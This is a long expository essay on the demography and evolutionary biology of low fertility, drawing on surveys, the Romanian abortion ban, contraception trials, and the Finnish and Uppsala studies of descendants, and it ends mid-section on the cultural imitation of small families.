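Having two children of the same sex also makes parents more likely to have a third. In *Children and Their Parents' Labor Supply* (1998), the economists Joshua Angrist and William Evans used 1980 American census data to compare mothers whose first two children were a boy and a girl with mothers whose first two were the same sex. About 37% of the first group had a third child, compared with 43% of the second. Chance decides a baby's sex, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

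A fitness maximizer would care very little about the next child's sex. Parents who have a third child because they have two boys apparently want a daughter more than they want another child. In the worked example, a third child worth 25 to most parents might be worth 35 to these parents, just above the cost of 30. Most parents of two boys or two girls still stopped.

Which sex parents hope for also depends on where and when they live. South Korean parents used to prefer sons, but in the 2025 survey 63% of respondents agreed that a family should have at least one daughter, and 35% that it should have at least one son. Even among people over 70, daughters were more popular.

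### Do people want more children than they can manage?

Gallup thinks practical obstacles, such as the cost of housing and child care, are more likely than changing attitudes to explain the low American birth rate, because the ideal family size has held steady while births have fallen. Many young Koreans and Japanese would agree. In the 2026 survey, between 60% and 69% of them said that a lighter financial burden would make them feel comfortable having as many children as they wanted. But the question asked which conditions would help, so it invited people to name obstacles.

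Japanese couples in Nara also said the expense of raising and educating children was their main reason for having fewer than their ideal number. Much of that expense was for cram schools and other lessons, and couples in which both partners had secure jobs or their own business gave the same reason. These parents could have had another child by spending less on each, so "too expensive" partly means that they preferred two well-educated children to three with less tutoring. This fits the quantity-quality trade-off. But parents may feel they have little choice if every other child in the class has a tutor.

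Goldin argues that the main obstacle to having children for educated women is uncertainty about whether the father will do his share. In her model, a woman with a degree can earn a high wage, but if she has a child with an unreliable father, she has to take a lower-paid job. She has the child only if its value to her is greater than her expected loss of earnings, which is the difference between the two wages multiplied by the chance that the father is unreliable. If the better job pays 50 more and a child is worth 20 to her, she has the child only if there is more than a 60% chance that he is reliable, because a 40% chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 20.

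In this model, births can fall without any change in how much women want children. Higher pay for educated women is enough to lower them, unless more men become reliable. The model fits the history of American women with degrees. Among those born in 1955, 28% never had a child, many perhaps because they put it off too long while building careers. Among those born in 1974, the share was 17.5%.

But each woman in Goldin's model has at most one child, so it explains why some women have none but does little to explain why mothers stop at two. Other obstacles also mostly affect whether people start a family. Kim (2026), in *Marriage in Korea*, reports that unmarried Koreans who want to marry blame a lack of suitable partners, the cost of housing and insecure work.

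In Hankook Research's *자녀의 필요성, 출산과 양육에 대한 인식* (2026), 72% of the Korean parents surveyed wanted no more children. Many of them were past childbearing age, but even among the 150 parents aged 18 to 49, only a third wanted another.

If every obstacle disappeared and everyone had their ideal number of children, averages in the rich countries in the table would range from about 1.9 to 2.7 children per woman. That would be a large rise for South Korea, but still far below the about nine births that a Genevan woman who married in her teens could expect before couples there began limiting births. Obstacles can therefore explain why many people who would like two children have one or none, but they don't explain why so few people want six.

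### Desires or norms?

When people state an ideal family size, they may be describing what they think a respectable family looks like more than what they want. *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, by Population Connection, an American group that campaigns for slower population growth, quotes Gallup's Frank Newport, who says the answers describe "an idealized state of affairs" and not what people think would be best for them personally.

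In *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, the sociologists Behrman, Marshall and Keusch tested how strong the preference for two children is. They showed 1,785 American women aged 18 to 35 descriptions of families that differed in number of children, money, working hours and whether the couple were married, and asked which family they preferred. The women did not clearly prefer two children to none, one or three. Having enough money to pay the bills and being married mattered more to them than the number of children.

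The women clearly preferred two children to four. The descriptions varied money separately from family size, so the women weren't rejecting four children only because they assumed the family would be poor, though they may still have imagined the extra work. The result fits a satiable desire that is about equally satisfied by one, two or three children better than it fits a strong wish for exactly two.

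Aassve (2024), in *Family ideals in an era of low fertility*, also questions the consensus on a two-child ideal that ordinary surveys had found. The researchers asked people in countries as different as Singapore and Norway to judge short descriptions of invented families, some of which varied the number of children (PsyPost, *What does the ideal family look like?*).

In the 2025 Korean survey, 53% agreed that it is good to have as many children as possible if circumstances allow, including only 34% of people aged 18 to 29. This seems to contradict the idea that people want a limited number of children, but only 1% of the same respondents called four or more children ideal. Most of those who agreed probably meant that three would be nice, or were worried about the country's shrinking population. A third of the people who thought they should have children gave keeping the nation going as one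 of their reasons.

The reasons people give for wanting children help explain why the desire fades. In the 2026 Korean survey, people who thought they should have children of their own could choose up to three reasons. The most common were a stable family (62%) and a happy life (46%), which two children can probably provide as well as six. Only 14% chose passing on their genes, the one reason on the list for which each additional child counts as much as the one before.

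### Is the stopping point fixed?

People's ideal family size changes quickly. If natural selection had built people to want two children, the ideal should be about the same everywhere and change very slowly. During the Great Recession, the ideal fell in Greece while actual family size stayed the same, according to N-IUSSP's *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe*. In Italy, the ideal held steady.

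In South Korea, the share of unmarried adults aged 25 to 49 who intend to have children rose from 29.5% in 2024 to 40.7% in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *6 Out of 10 Unmarried Men and Women "Considering Marriage"* (2026). Evolved drives can't have changed in two years, so people's stated wishes must depend heavily on their circumstances and on what those around them think.

The average ideal of 1.6 children among young Koreans is therefore evidence against a built-in stopping point at two, but not against satiability. In the worked example, the parent who stops at two when a child costs 30 would stop at one if the cost rose to 70. Ideals may also be lower because people are used to seeing small families, though where such norms come from is a separate question.

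The ideal number of children can also be far higher than two. In a 2012 survey, women in Niger said their ideal was about nine children, more than the 7.6 that women there had by their forties. Children in Niger can help with farm work and support their parents in old age, so a fifth or sixth child may be worth nearly as much as the first. People in rich countries seem to reach a point where they want no more children, but that point depends on what children do for their parents and what they cost.

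## Did contraception cut the link between sex and births?

For most of human history, wanting only a few children made less difference than it does now, because sex produced babies whatever the parents wanted. Before couples in Geneva began limiting births, a woman there who married at about 22 could expect to have seven children.

The usual evolutionary explanation of small families starts from the fact that people who had sex often and looked after the resulting babies left many descendants. Strongly wanting a particular number of children would have added little, so natural selection never strongly favoured it. Contraception then let couples have sex without conceiving, and love for a child usually takes hold only once the child exists. On this account, low fertility is a case of evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait shaped by past conditions yields worse reproductive results in present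 ones. Sexual desire is as strong as ever but no longer leads to many births.

If families are small mainly because contraception cut the link between sex and births, births should fall when good contraceptives arrive and not much earlier. They should rise again if a government takes contraceptives away, and few couples should go to much trouble to have a baby. Malcolm Potts, a family planning specialist, made a similar claim in 1997, writing that family size had fallen markedly wherever law, policy, custom and cost didn't keep people from using birth control. *Does Abortion Liberalisation Accelerate Fertility Decline?* (Fernández and Juif, 2023) quotes him as an example of a common view among demographers.

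### Small families before the pill

The United States had already been through a long fall in births by 1960, when doctors there could first prescribe the pill as a contraceptive. By Goldin's figures, the total fertility rate of white American women had fallen to 3.17 by 1920 and to 2.12 by 1935, less than half its 1870 level. Better child survival explains part of this, but the number of children who would have lived to age five also fell, by about 40%. Condoms and diaphragms were on sale by the 1930s, but Goldin says that nineteenth-century couples greatly reduced births without modern methods, and that abortion apparently played little part.

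European elites had limited births through withdrawal and late marriage, and ordinary Europeans had moderate birth rates too. *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett 1994) compares six European countries in the early nineteenth century with the poorest countries of 1990, excluding China and India. The European countries had about 31 births a year per 1,000 people, and the poor countries had 38. The comparison is rough because these rates depend partly on the share of people of childbearing age.

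Births don't always fall much where contraceptives are available. Many people in sub-Saharan Africa can get them, yet fertility there remains high on average, as Alvergne and Stevens (2021) point out in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*.

These examples are compatible with a weaker form of the mismatch account. Withdrawal and abstinence take self-restraint, whereas modern methods let a couple stop at two children with very little effort. Modern contraception might therefore have made small families much more common, even though they were possible without it. Whether it did depends on how many births it prevents that couples would not otherwise have prevented.

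### How much does access lower births?

Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, asked whether women in developing countries had many children because they couldn't get contraceptives or because they wanted many. One of his measures, desired fertility, is a country's total fertility rate excluding births beyond the number each mother said in a survey that she wanted. In Cameroon in 1978, the total rate was 6.4 and the desired rate was 6.1. In Sri Lanka in 1987, they were 2.6 and 2.2. Across 57 surveys, differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90% of the differences in actual fertility.

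A mother of five may say she wanted five because she doesn't want to call any of them a mistake. Pritchett therefore repeated the calculation using answers about future childbearing, such as the share of women with two, four or six children who wanted no more. The result hardly changed. He concluded that family planning programmes explain at most 5% of the differences in fertility between countries.

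He also explains why the price of contraceptives should matter so little. For a household living on $1,500 a year, he estimates the lifetime cost of a child at over $5,000, roughly a hundred times the cost of avoiding a birth. He compares contraceptives to motor oil, which is a small part of the cost of running a car, and argues that free oil wouldn't persuade many more people to buy a car.

Contraceptives can be the means by which births fall without being the cause. Indonesian fertility fell by a quarter between 1982 and 1987. One study that Pritchett cites attributes 75% of the fall to wider use of contraceptives, but only 4% to 8% to the expansion of family planning services. Couples were using more contraceptives mainly because they wanted fewer children.

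*The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso. Women near 50 randomly chosen health centres received vouchers for free contraception, and women near another 50 received a 10% discount. After three years the first group had no fewer births than the second, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest effect. Free contraception did not reduce births even among women who had said beforehand that they couldn't afford it.

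J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* reports that about 92% of the participants wanted more children, and many wanted six. A woman who wants six children can still use contraceptives to space them. Alvergne and Stevens report that women in rural Gambia use contraceptives to recover between births so that they can bear more children later.

The table compares this trial with estimates that Pritchett and Fernández and Juif report from other researchers.

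| Change in access | Effect on births |
|---|---|
| Price of the pill cut from $38 a year to nothing, developing countries | about 0.26 fewer per woman, or under 5% |
| Free pills and condoms delivered to homes, Matlab, Bangladesh, from 1975 | 1.8% higher than in comparison villages in the second year |
| More family planning services, Indonesia, 1982–1987 | about 1% to 2% lower |
| Free contraceptives, rural Burkina Faso, 2018–2021 | no change |
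| Abortion made legal throughout the United States, 1973 | about 4% lower |

In a study of 185 countries from 1970 to 2019, Fernández and Juif found no reliable link between more liberal abortion laws and falling fertility. They note that access to abortion in Oslo in the 1960s led women to have children later but not to have fewer.

Several researchers think Pritchett underestimated the effect of family planning programmes. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with him that social and economic change lowers fertility but rejected his claim that family planning has only a small effect. Pritchett accepts that a more intensive programme begun in Matlab in 1977 had some influence. C-Fam, a group that campaigns against abortion, reports in *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack* that a later re-test by Günther and Harttgen mostly confirmed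 his findings, but that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than others to have the number of children they wanted. What women tell interviewers is also an imperfect guide. *Women's fertility desires and contraceptive behavior in three peri-urban communities* cites studies from Ghana, Honduras, Morocco and elsewhere in which women's stated wishes often didn't match their use of contraception.

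Contraception may also change what people want, and a three-year trial would miss most of that effect. Goldin argues that American women who could control when they had children married later, studied longer and planned careers. In her view, these indirect effects were larger than the direct effect on births. A woman who has spent ten years becoming a surgeon may want fewer children than her grandmother did. If so, the pill lowered American fertility partly by changing women's plans.

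### Romania's ban

In 1965 Romania had about four abortions for every live birth, because abortion was legal and the main method of birth control. In October 1966 the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu banned it for most women and cut off the supply of modern contraceptives. The total fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year (Pop-Eleches, 2009, *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*). Fertility stayed high for three or four years, then fell as couples adapted, but it remained somewhat above the rates in Hungary and Bulgaria for most of the next two decades.

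Part of the jump came from women having children earlier than they had planned. A woman who had an unexpected baby in 1968 could be more careful afterwards and still end up with the number of children she had planned. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, think this is mostly what happened. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), they compare completed fertility in Romania and Bulgaria. Romania's was already higher, but the gap didn't grow much while the ban lasted.

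The demographer Lyman Stone disagrees. His *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil* (2026) compares Romania with several neighbours and finds that women who spent most of their fertile years under the ban had more children than women of the same age in any of those countries. Pop-Eleches reached a similar result using Hungarian women for comparison, estimating that the most exposed women had about 0.5 more children over their lives, an increase of 25%. A lasting rise therefore seems more likely than none, though its size depends on the countries chosen for comparison.

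Some of the increase may have come from financial incentives, because the government also raised taxes on the childless and payments to parents. Stone notes that fifth births rose by 53% between 1966 and 1970, even though women with four children could still have legal abortions. Pop-Eleches considers the payments too small to matter much.

Even if the ban caused the whole increase, it raised the average only from about 2 children to about 2.5. Romanian couples had lost legal abortion and most modern contraceptives, but they didn't return to having seven children. Stone reports that women in a 1975 survey wanted 2.22 children on average, and that many took serious risks to stay near that number. By the late 1980s, Romanian women were dying in pregnancy and childbirth at ten times the rate in any other European country, largely because of botched illegal abortions.

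The new government lifted the ban in December 1989, and births promptly fell by about 30%. The total fertility rate dropped from 3.22 to 2.10 among women with only a primary education, and from 1.41 to 1.02 among university-educated women. Pop-Eleches used births in neighbouring Moldova, where the law hadn't changed, to allow for the economic collapse of those years. The ban had pushed some women, especially those with little schooling, well past the number of children they wanted. This fits the mismatch account, in which sexual desire leads to births when people can't easily prevent them.

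Where couples can prevent conception, restricting abortion may even lower births. Matysiak and van der Velde (2025), in *The Short-Term Fertility Impact of Abortion Law Restrictions*, found that births fell immediately by about 6.6% after one restriction. They think the restriction made pregnancy seem riskier, so more women avoided it.

### Unplanned pregnancies

Sex still leads to many unplanned pregnancies. Between 2015 and 2019, about 121 million pregnancies a year worldwide, or 48% of the total, were unintended, according to a United Nations report covered by the Indian newspaper Udayavani. The figure includes pregnancies that women wanted to have later. Many unintended pregnancies end in abortion.

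Wealth doesn't eliminate unintended pregnancy. Most of the European countries with above-average rates are high-income, according to Global Issues' *WHO publishes first-ever country estimates on unintended pregnancy, abortion* (2022).

Some unintended pregnancies happen because women stop using contraception. Alvergne and Stevens report that about one in five women who have used a modern method give it up while they still want to avoid pregnancy. The most common reasons are side effects and health worries, well ahead of cost, availability or a partner's wishes. Women who stop over side effects or health worries do so because they dislike what the method does to their bodies, not because they secretly want a baby.

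Contraception has weakened the link between sex and births without cutting it. If contraception were perfect, fertility would be lower than it is now, including in countries where people already have fewer children than they call ideal.

### Is there a separate wish for a baby?

Many couples stop using contraception in order to conceive, and most American mothers have a second child after they know how much work the first one was. Some couples who can't conceive go through months of IVF treatment, which has nothing to do with sexual pleasure. If people had only sexual desire and a love of children already born, couples with reliable contraception would have children only by accident. People must therefore want children for their own sake, at least up to a point, so the simplest version of the mismatch account is wrong.

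It is harder to tell whether the wish for children is an evolved drive like sexual desire or something people learn from others. *'They are my future'*, a study of women with disabilities in Ghana, lists "sexual drive" and "maternal drive" as separate theories of childbearing, among several others. But it describes the maternal drive as the idea that motherhood is a typical part of being a woman, which could just as easily be a social expectation.

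Wang and Feng (2026), in *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults*, analysed the reasons that 10,671 married or cohabiting people gave for having children. They grouped the answers into emotional fulfilment, family responsibility and traditional utility. Emotional fulfilment is the closest to a longing for a baby, but people who report it may be repeating their culture's beliefs about what a child will bring. Better evidence would come from people who long for a baby when they had planned not to have one and nobody around them expects them to.

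Ideal family sizes vary too much between countries for people to have an inborn target number of children, but evolution may still have given people a general liking for babies, with the number they want depending on their circumstances.

### Which drive misgeneralized?

Contraception makes sexual desire the clearest case of an evolved drive that people can satisfy without having children. But the Romanian figures suggest that taking away legal abortion and modern contraceptives adds only about half a child per woman, a tenth of the fall from seven births to two. Genevan elites had made most of that reduction long before modern contraceptives existed.

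Most of the fall in births therefore happened because people want children, but only a limited number. This wish didn't necessarily change when births fell. A couple in 1600 who would have been happy with three children often had seven, so their wish had little effect on how many descendants they had. Once people were willing and able to control births, the same wish began to determine how many children they had.

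Parents' devotion to their first two children has also become a reason not to have a third. When many babies died, parents who took better care of their children raised more survivors, but nearly all children in rich countries now survive.

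## Do small families leave more descendants in the long run?

Parents who devote themselves to a few children could still have more descendants in the long run. If two well-educated, well-off children went on to have larger families than four poorer ones, a couple who stopped at two could end up with more great-grandchildren than a couple who had four. Evolutionary researchers call this the adaptive explanation of low fertility. If it is right, people's drives still serve genetic fitness, but over a longer period than a count of children covers, so small families aren't a case of misgeneralization.

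### Why birds don't lay as many eggs as they can

The idea that smaller families can leave more descendants comes from the British ornithologist David Lack. Before him, biologists thought that birds with high death rates laid large clutches to keep their species going. In 1947 Lack objected that selection works on individuals, so birds that raise fewer young than they can are soon outnumbered by the offspring of their neighbours, even if smaller broods would benefit the species. He proposed that birds lay as many eggs as the number of young they can feed on average.

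Suppose that 90% of the chicks survive in a nest of four, 75% in a nest of six, 60% in a nest of eight and 40% in a nest of ten. The parents then raise, on average, 3.6, 4.5, 4.8 and 4.0 young. A clutch of eight produces the most surviving young, and a bird that lays ten raises fewer because it can't feed them all.

Lack tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If he was right, nests left alone should have produced the most survivors. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports that they did in some experiments, but that enlarged broods did better in others. Kestrels with extra chicks raised more young that season but died sooner, so they had fewer later chances to breed.

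Having more offspring can also reduce how much those offspring reproduce. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) cites experiments in which collared flycatchers from enlarged broods were less likely to breed and laid fewer eggs in their first season. In one species of wasp, crowding barely affected how many young survived but made them smaller and less fertile. Counting survivors would not reveal these effects, so researchers who study human fitness often count grandchildren instead of children.

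### What parents pay for each child

Life-history theory extends Lack's reasoning to an animal's whole life. An animal has limited time and energy to divide among growing, staying alive, finding mates, having young and looking after them. In a given environment, selection favours the division that leaves the most descendants. Breeding early leaves less energy for growth, and having more young leaves less for each one.

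Becker reached a similar trade-off in economics. In a simplified version of his model, parents with income I choose the number of children n, the amount q to spend on each one, and the amount z to spend on everything else:

I = nq + z

If parents spend the same amount, q, on each of their n children, one more child costs them q, and spending one more unit on every child costs n. So another child costs more when parents spend more on each one, and raising that spending costs less when they have fewer children.

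Suppose a couple with an income of 100 would have three children and spend 10 on each. With an income of 200, they would have two and spend 30 on each, doubling their total spending on children from 30 to 60. A third child would then cost them 30 instead of 10. Becker used this reasoning to explain how births could fall as incomes rose without parents losing interest in children.

Economists and biologists mean different things by the "quality" of a child. In Becker's model, parents want children who do well, so piano lessons add to quality even if the child never has a family. In life-history theory, quality is a child's ability to survive and reproduce, so the lessons count only if they eventually lead to more descendants. Becker's model can therefore explain small families whether or not they are good for fitness.

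The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan combined the two approaches. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) point out in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* that foragers live by skills that take decades to learn. Chimpanzees can feed themselves from about age six, but hunter-gatherer children eat more than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood. Adults peak at the hardest kinds of hunting and gathering only in their mid-thirties. Kaplan and colleagues think people therefore evolved a readiness to invest more in each child, and in themselves, wherever skills bring high returns.

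Among foragers, parents were ready to invest in each child, but plentiful food still led to more births because well-fed women conceive more easily. Money and land don't affect a woman's fertility in the same way, and modern jobs reward more and more schooling. Better child survival also makes each birth more expensive on average, because parents are more likely to support the child to adulthood. Parents respond by starting later, having fewer children and spending more on each.

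On this account, parents' investment in their children's skills is a learned drive that has misgeneralized. It still produces skilled, successful children, but their success no longer gives the parents more grandchildren. Kaplan and colleagues concede that their analyses of American families are not conclusive, partly because they did some of them before forming the hypotheses.

### How much better would two children have to do?

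A couple's number of grandchildren is their number of children times the average number of children each child has. A couple with two children will have fewer grandchildren than a couple with four unless the two children have, on average, at least twice as many children each. For example, if the four children have two each, the two must average four each to match the total of eight.

The smaller family could also catch up gradually if each of its descendants had slightly more children than each descendant of the larger family, because the advantage compounds. The table shows how long a line that starts with two children would take to overtake one that starts with four, assuming 28-year generations.

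| Extra children per descendant in the smaller family's line | Generations needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 420 |
| 10% | 8 | 224 |
| 20% | 4 | 112 |
| 50% | 2 | 56 |
| 100% | 1 | 28 |

Having fewer children and leaving each of them more money produces more descendants only if the money eventually pays for a bigger family or saves heirs from dying young or staying single. If every generation saves its money for just two children, the line gets richer but never larger. In a society where half of all children died or never married, two children who both married could match four with average prospects. Where almost everyone survives, that advantage is much smaller.

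Several researchers have built mathematical models in which inherited wealth makes up for having fewer children. In 1990 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled parents who pass on wealth as well as genes. In such a model, the number of children that leaves the most descendants many generations later can be smaller than the number that gives the most grandchildren. Boone and Kessler proposed in 1999 that status protects a family during rare disasters. A family that gives up some births to keep its rank would grow slowly in good times but lose fewer members in a famine, because people of high rank are the last to go hungry.

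A disaster would have to be very selective for a richer, slower-growing family line to end up with more descendants. Suppose one line grows by half in each generation without a disaster, and a richer one grows by a fifth. After ten such generations, the first has grown 58-fold and the second only sixfold. If a famine then kills half of the richer line, it must kill about 95% of the other for the richer line to come out ahead. If famines come every five generations, each must kill about 84% of the faster-growing line. Such disasters have happened, but a theory that relies on them works only if they are frequent or extremely unequal.

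Richer and better-educated people also tend to have children later, which makes a growing family line expand more slowly. If each couple has three children, the number of descendants, weighted by relatedness, rises by half every generation. Over 120 years, a line whose members have children at 24 goes through five generations and grows 7.6-fold, while one whose members have children at 30 goes through four and grows 5.1-fold.

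Having children earlier leaves fewer descendants in the long run when families are too small to replace themselves. If each couple has 1.5 children, the line shrinks by a quarter each generation, to 32% of its original size after four generations and 24% after five. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) note in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* that where births are below replacement, earlier childbearing may only bring a line to extinction sooner.

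### Finnish families before the fertility decline

If having fewer children ever helped people leave more descendants, it should have done so where food was short and many children died. Gillespie and colleagues tested this with church registers from four Finnish parishes, following 437 women born between 1709 and 1815, their 2,888 children and their 6,470 grandchildren. Frost and rain often ruined harvests in these years, and fewer than half of the children lived to have children of their own.

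In landowning and landless families alike, each extra birth lowered the share of a woman's children who went on to have families by about three percentage points. Among landowners, the children who did have families had more children if they came from a large family, which made up for the loss. Among the landless, nothing made up for it, so grandchildren per birth fell as women had more births.

The Finnish trade-off between family size and grandchildren per birth was real, but much too weak to favour small families. On the straight line that Gillespie and colleagues fitted for the landless, a woman with two births could expect about 2.5 grandchildren per birth, or five in total, and a woman with four could expect about 2.2 per birth, or about nine in total. The smaller family had about a tenth more grandchildren per birth, but needed twice as many to match the larger family's total. If the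 line holds for very large families, the number of grandchildren peaks at about eleven births, nearly twice the landless average of 5.9.

Finnish landowners averaged 7.5 births, more than the landless, and had more grandchildren, 18 compared with 12. This is a problem for Boone and Kessler's theory, which should apply well to a place with recurring famines. The landowners had rank and land to protect, but they didn't protect them by having smaller families than their poorer neighbours.

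Registers can make large families look less harmful or more harmful than they were. A healthy or unusually rich couple may have many children and also look after them well, which hides the harm. But parents who lose a baby often have another, so some families had many births because their children died, which exaggerates the harm.

Other societies without modern birth control show a similar pattern. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of farmers and historical populations and found that women with more births nearly always had more surviving children, even if each additional birth added less. The exception was a study of Dogon farmers in Mali, in which the predicted number of surviving children peaked at 4.1 for women with about 10.5 births, far more births than most women have today.

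Siblings do reduce each other's chances of having children where families pass on land or animals. In part of rural Ethiopia, the government redistributed land, so young men didn't depend on their parents for a farm, and having brothers made little difference to how many children they had. Where sons still inherited, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* suggests that Finnish siblings may also have competed for inheritances and spouses.

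Parents in such places usually dealt with this by favouring some children, for instance leaving the farm to the eldest son, and went on having more. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that having few children to give each a better start is largely a modern strategy. This counts against the adaptive explanation and also raises a difficulty for Kaplan. If evolution gave people a tendency to limit births when investing in children greatly improves their prospects, we should see clearer signs of it in societies with farms and herds to inherit.

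### Albuquerque and Uppsala

In one of the first tests in a rich country, Kaplan and three co-workers interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993 to find out whether men with moderate-sized families had the most grandchildren. They found no sign of this, though the children of men with smaller families were better educated and better paid. Studies of American military personnel and German doctors gave similar results. But all these studies stopped at the second generation, and none sampled a whole population.

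Goodman and colleagues had much better data. They started with 13,672 babies born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, whose families were typical of Sweden in births and infant deaths. They used hospital records and the 1930 census to find the size of the family each baby was born into. They then used national registers to trace all the babies' descendants to the end of 2009, along with their school marks, incomes, marriages and children.

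The table follows the parents of these babies down to their great-grandchildren. The birth figures include people who died young or had no children.

| Children in the original family | Children who went to university | Grandchildren who did | Great-grandchildren who did | Births per child | Births per grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 41.4% | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 3–4 | 12.9% | 36.9% | 40.7% | 1.68 | 1.84 |
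| 5–6 | 9.9% | 33.7% | 40.8% | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 7 or more | 4.0% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 1.65 | 1.86 |

Children from small families got better school marks, went to university more often and earned more, and some of the advantage reached their grandchildren. The gain was largest in high-status families. Goodman and colleagues adjusted for the parents' status and for conditions at birth, so the advantage doesn't come only from educated parents having fewer children.

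Children from small families did not have more children themselves. Those from families of one or two children had 1.65 children on average, the same as those from families of seven or more. A couple with two children could therefore expect about 3.3 grandchildren, and a couple with four about 6.7. The two children would have needed about 3.4 children each to match the larger family. Grandchildren in lines that began with large families also had slightly more children each than those in lines that began with small ones.

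Goodman and colleagues also looked for the family size that left the most descendants among the Uppsala babies once they had become parents. They compared each person's number of children with their number of grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and with an estimate of how many more children all their living descendants will have, weighted by relatedness. Each measure rose in a nearly straight line with family size and did not level off even in the largest families, so the best number of children was far above the average of 1.7.

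Parents' high status increased the number of children their own children had, but the effect lasted only one generation. Children of the highest-status families had 1.85 children on average, compared with 1.62 for children of unskilled workers, mainly because fewer of the high-status sons were childless. Kolk later found the same pattern for income. Among the grandchildren the gap had closed, with an average of 1.80 children for those from the highest-status families and 1.84 for those from unskilled workers' families.

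By 2009 the great-grandchildren of the highest-status families had an average of 0.40 children each, compared with 0.77 for the great-grandchildren of unskilled workers. But many of the high-status descendants were still young, and their families had waited longer to have children in every generation. Once Goodman and colleagues accounted for age at first birth, they found little or no remaining effect of status.

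The 1930 records miss siblings born after that year, so some of the "small" families were larger than they appear. Goodman and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis for babies born before 1921, whose parents had mostly finished having children by 1930, and the results barely changed. Sweden is also an unusually equal country. Growing up in a small family may raise income more elsewhere, but that would not necessarily lead to more births.

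### More time, a disaster or better marriages

Defenders of the adaptive explanation can reply that four generations aren't enough. With 10% more births per generation, the descendants of a two-child family would need eight generations to catch up with those of a four-child family. But that advantage should be visible in each generation, and in Uppsala it wasn't. Any later gain in births would also have to come from an educational advantage that had nearly disappeared. The gap in university attendance between the smallest and largest families was 10.8 percentage points among the children, 9.1 among the grandchildren and 3.6 among the great-grandchildren.

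The relatedness-weighted score can't settle this point because it is calculated as if all living descendants of the same age, sex and number of children had the same prospects. It would therefore leave out any benefit money might bring after 2009.

A stronger reply is that richer lines might survive disasters better. Sweden stayed out of the Second World War and had no famine in these years, so the Uppsala data can't test this, and nobody can rule it out for some future catastrophe. But if having fewer children had helped rich families' lines survive past disasters, rich people before the fertility decline should have limited their families to some extent. Finnish landowners didn't, and neither did the richest English testators before 1780. Wealth doesn't always protect people either, because revolutions and invading armies sometimes target the rich.

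A good start in life might also lead to a better marriage. In Uppsala, 91.1% of surviving children from the smallest families had married by the age of 40, compared with 90.7% from the largest. Among the grandchildren, the figures were 81.2% and 81.5%. The descendants of small families may have married richer or better-educated people, which the study didn't measure. But a better match matters for fitness only if it leads to more descendants, and the birth counts would have included them.

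Childless people are a further difficulty for the idea that small families leave more descendants, because they have no children to benefit from their money. A woman who spends her twenties and thirties on a career and never has a child can help only nieces and nephews. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that researchers should focus less on how many children people decide to have and more on why they keep postponing them. Many people may put off having children to improve their own position, regardless of the effect on their heirs.

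A study of Tibetan villages in western China suggests that a family can sometimes have more grandchildren when fewer of its children become parents. Men with a son who became a monk had about 15% more grandchildren than men with the same number of children and no monk. The monk normally had no children, but his brothers didn't have to share the family's property with him. *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* repeats the comparison for the 236 men with at least two sons. Its estimate is similar but very uncertain, ranging from 14% fewer grandchildren to 51% more. Richer families may also have been more willing to give up a son to a monastery, in which case their wealth could explain the difference.

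Even if the result holds, it comes from farming families that divide property among sons, and these men did not have fewer children. To support the adaptive explanation for modern small families, researchers would have to find couples who limited births and eventually had more descendants than equally rich couples who didn't. Nine or ten generations have passed since the Genevan families began limiting births around 1700, long enough for an advantage of 10% per generation to show. Their genealogies would have to follow daughters as well as sons, because half of a family's descendants come through daughters and usually have other surnames.

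## Do small families spread by imitation, and will natural selection reverse them?

In the studies done so far, people in rich countries who have small families leave fewer descendants than people who have large ones. If everyone had as many children as their parents did, small families would become rarer with each generation, but they have become the norm. Many couples may have separately decided to have fewer children because their circumstances changed in the same way, or they may have picked up the habit from people other than their parents. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how habits and ideas spread as people learn from each other, think copying caused much of the shift to small families.

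In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, the anthropologist Heidi Colleran (2016) reviews models of how small families spread by imitation. She separates the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility, and suspects that each has different causes. Imitation can't fully explain the origin, because somebody has to have a small family before anyone can copy it. Most of the models assume that people of high status already have fewer children, as European elites did by the eighteenth century. Economic pressure could have started the decline and imitation could have spread it.

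### Copying successful people

Young people can't test every way of living, so it makes sense for them to copy someone who has done well. They usually can't tell which habits led to that person's success and copy many of them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue that people evolved to learn this way because it worked well on average, even though it sometimes spreads harmful habits.

In the 1980s they applied the idea to family size. Becoming a teacher or manager takes years of study and work, which compete with having children. Far fewer people can hold such positions than can become parents, so those who have fewer children have an advantage in competing for them. People in these positions are also unusually visible. A teacher with one child may influence hundreds of pupils, while a farmer with six children mostly influences those six. Pupils who want the teacher's standing may copy the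 long schooling and late marriage, and so end up with a small family without having aimed for one.

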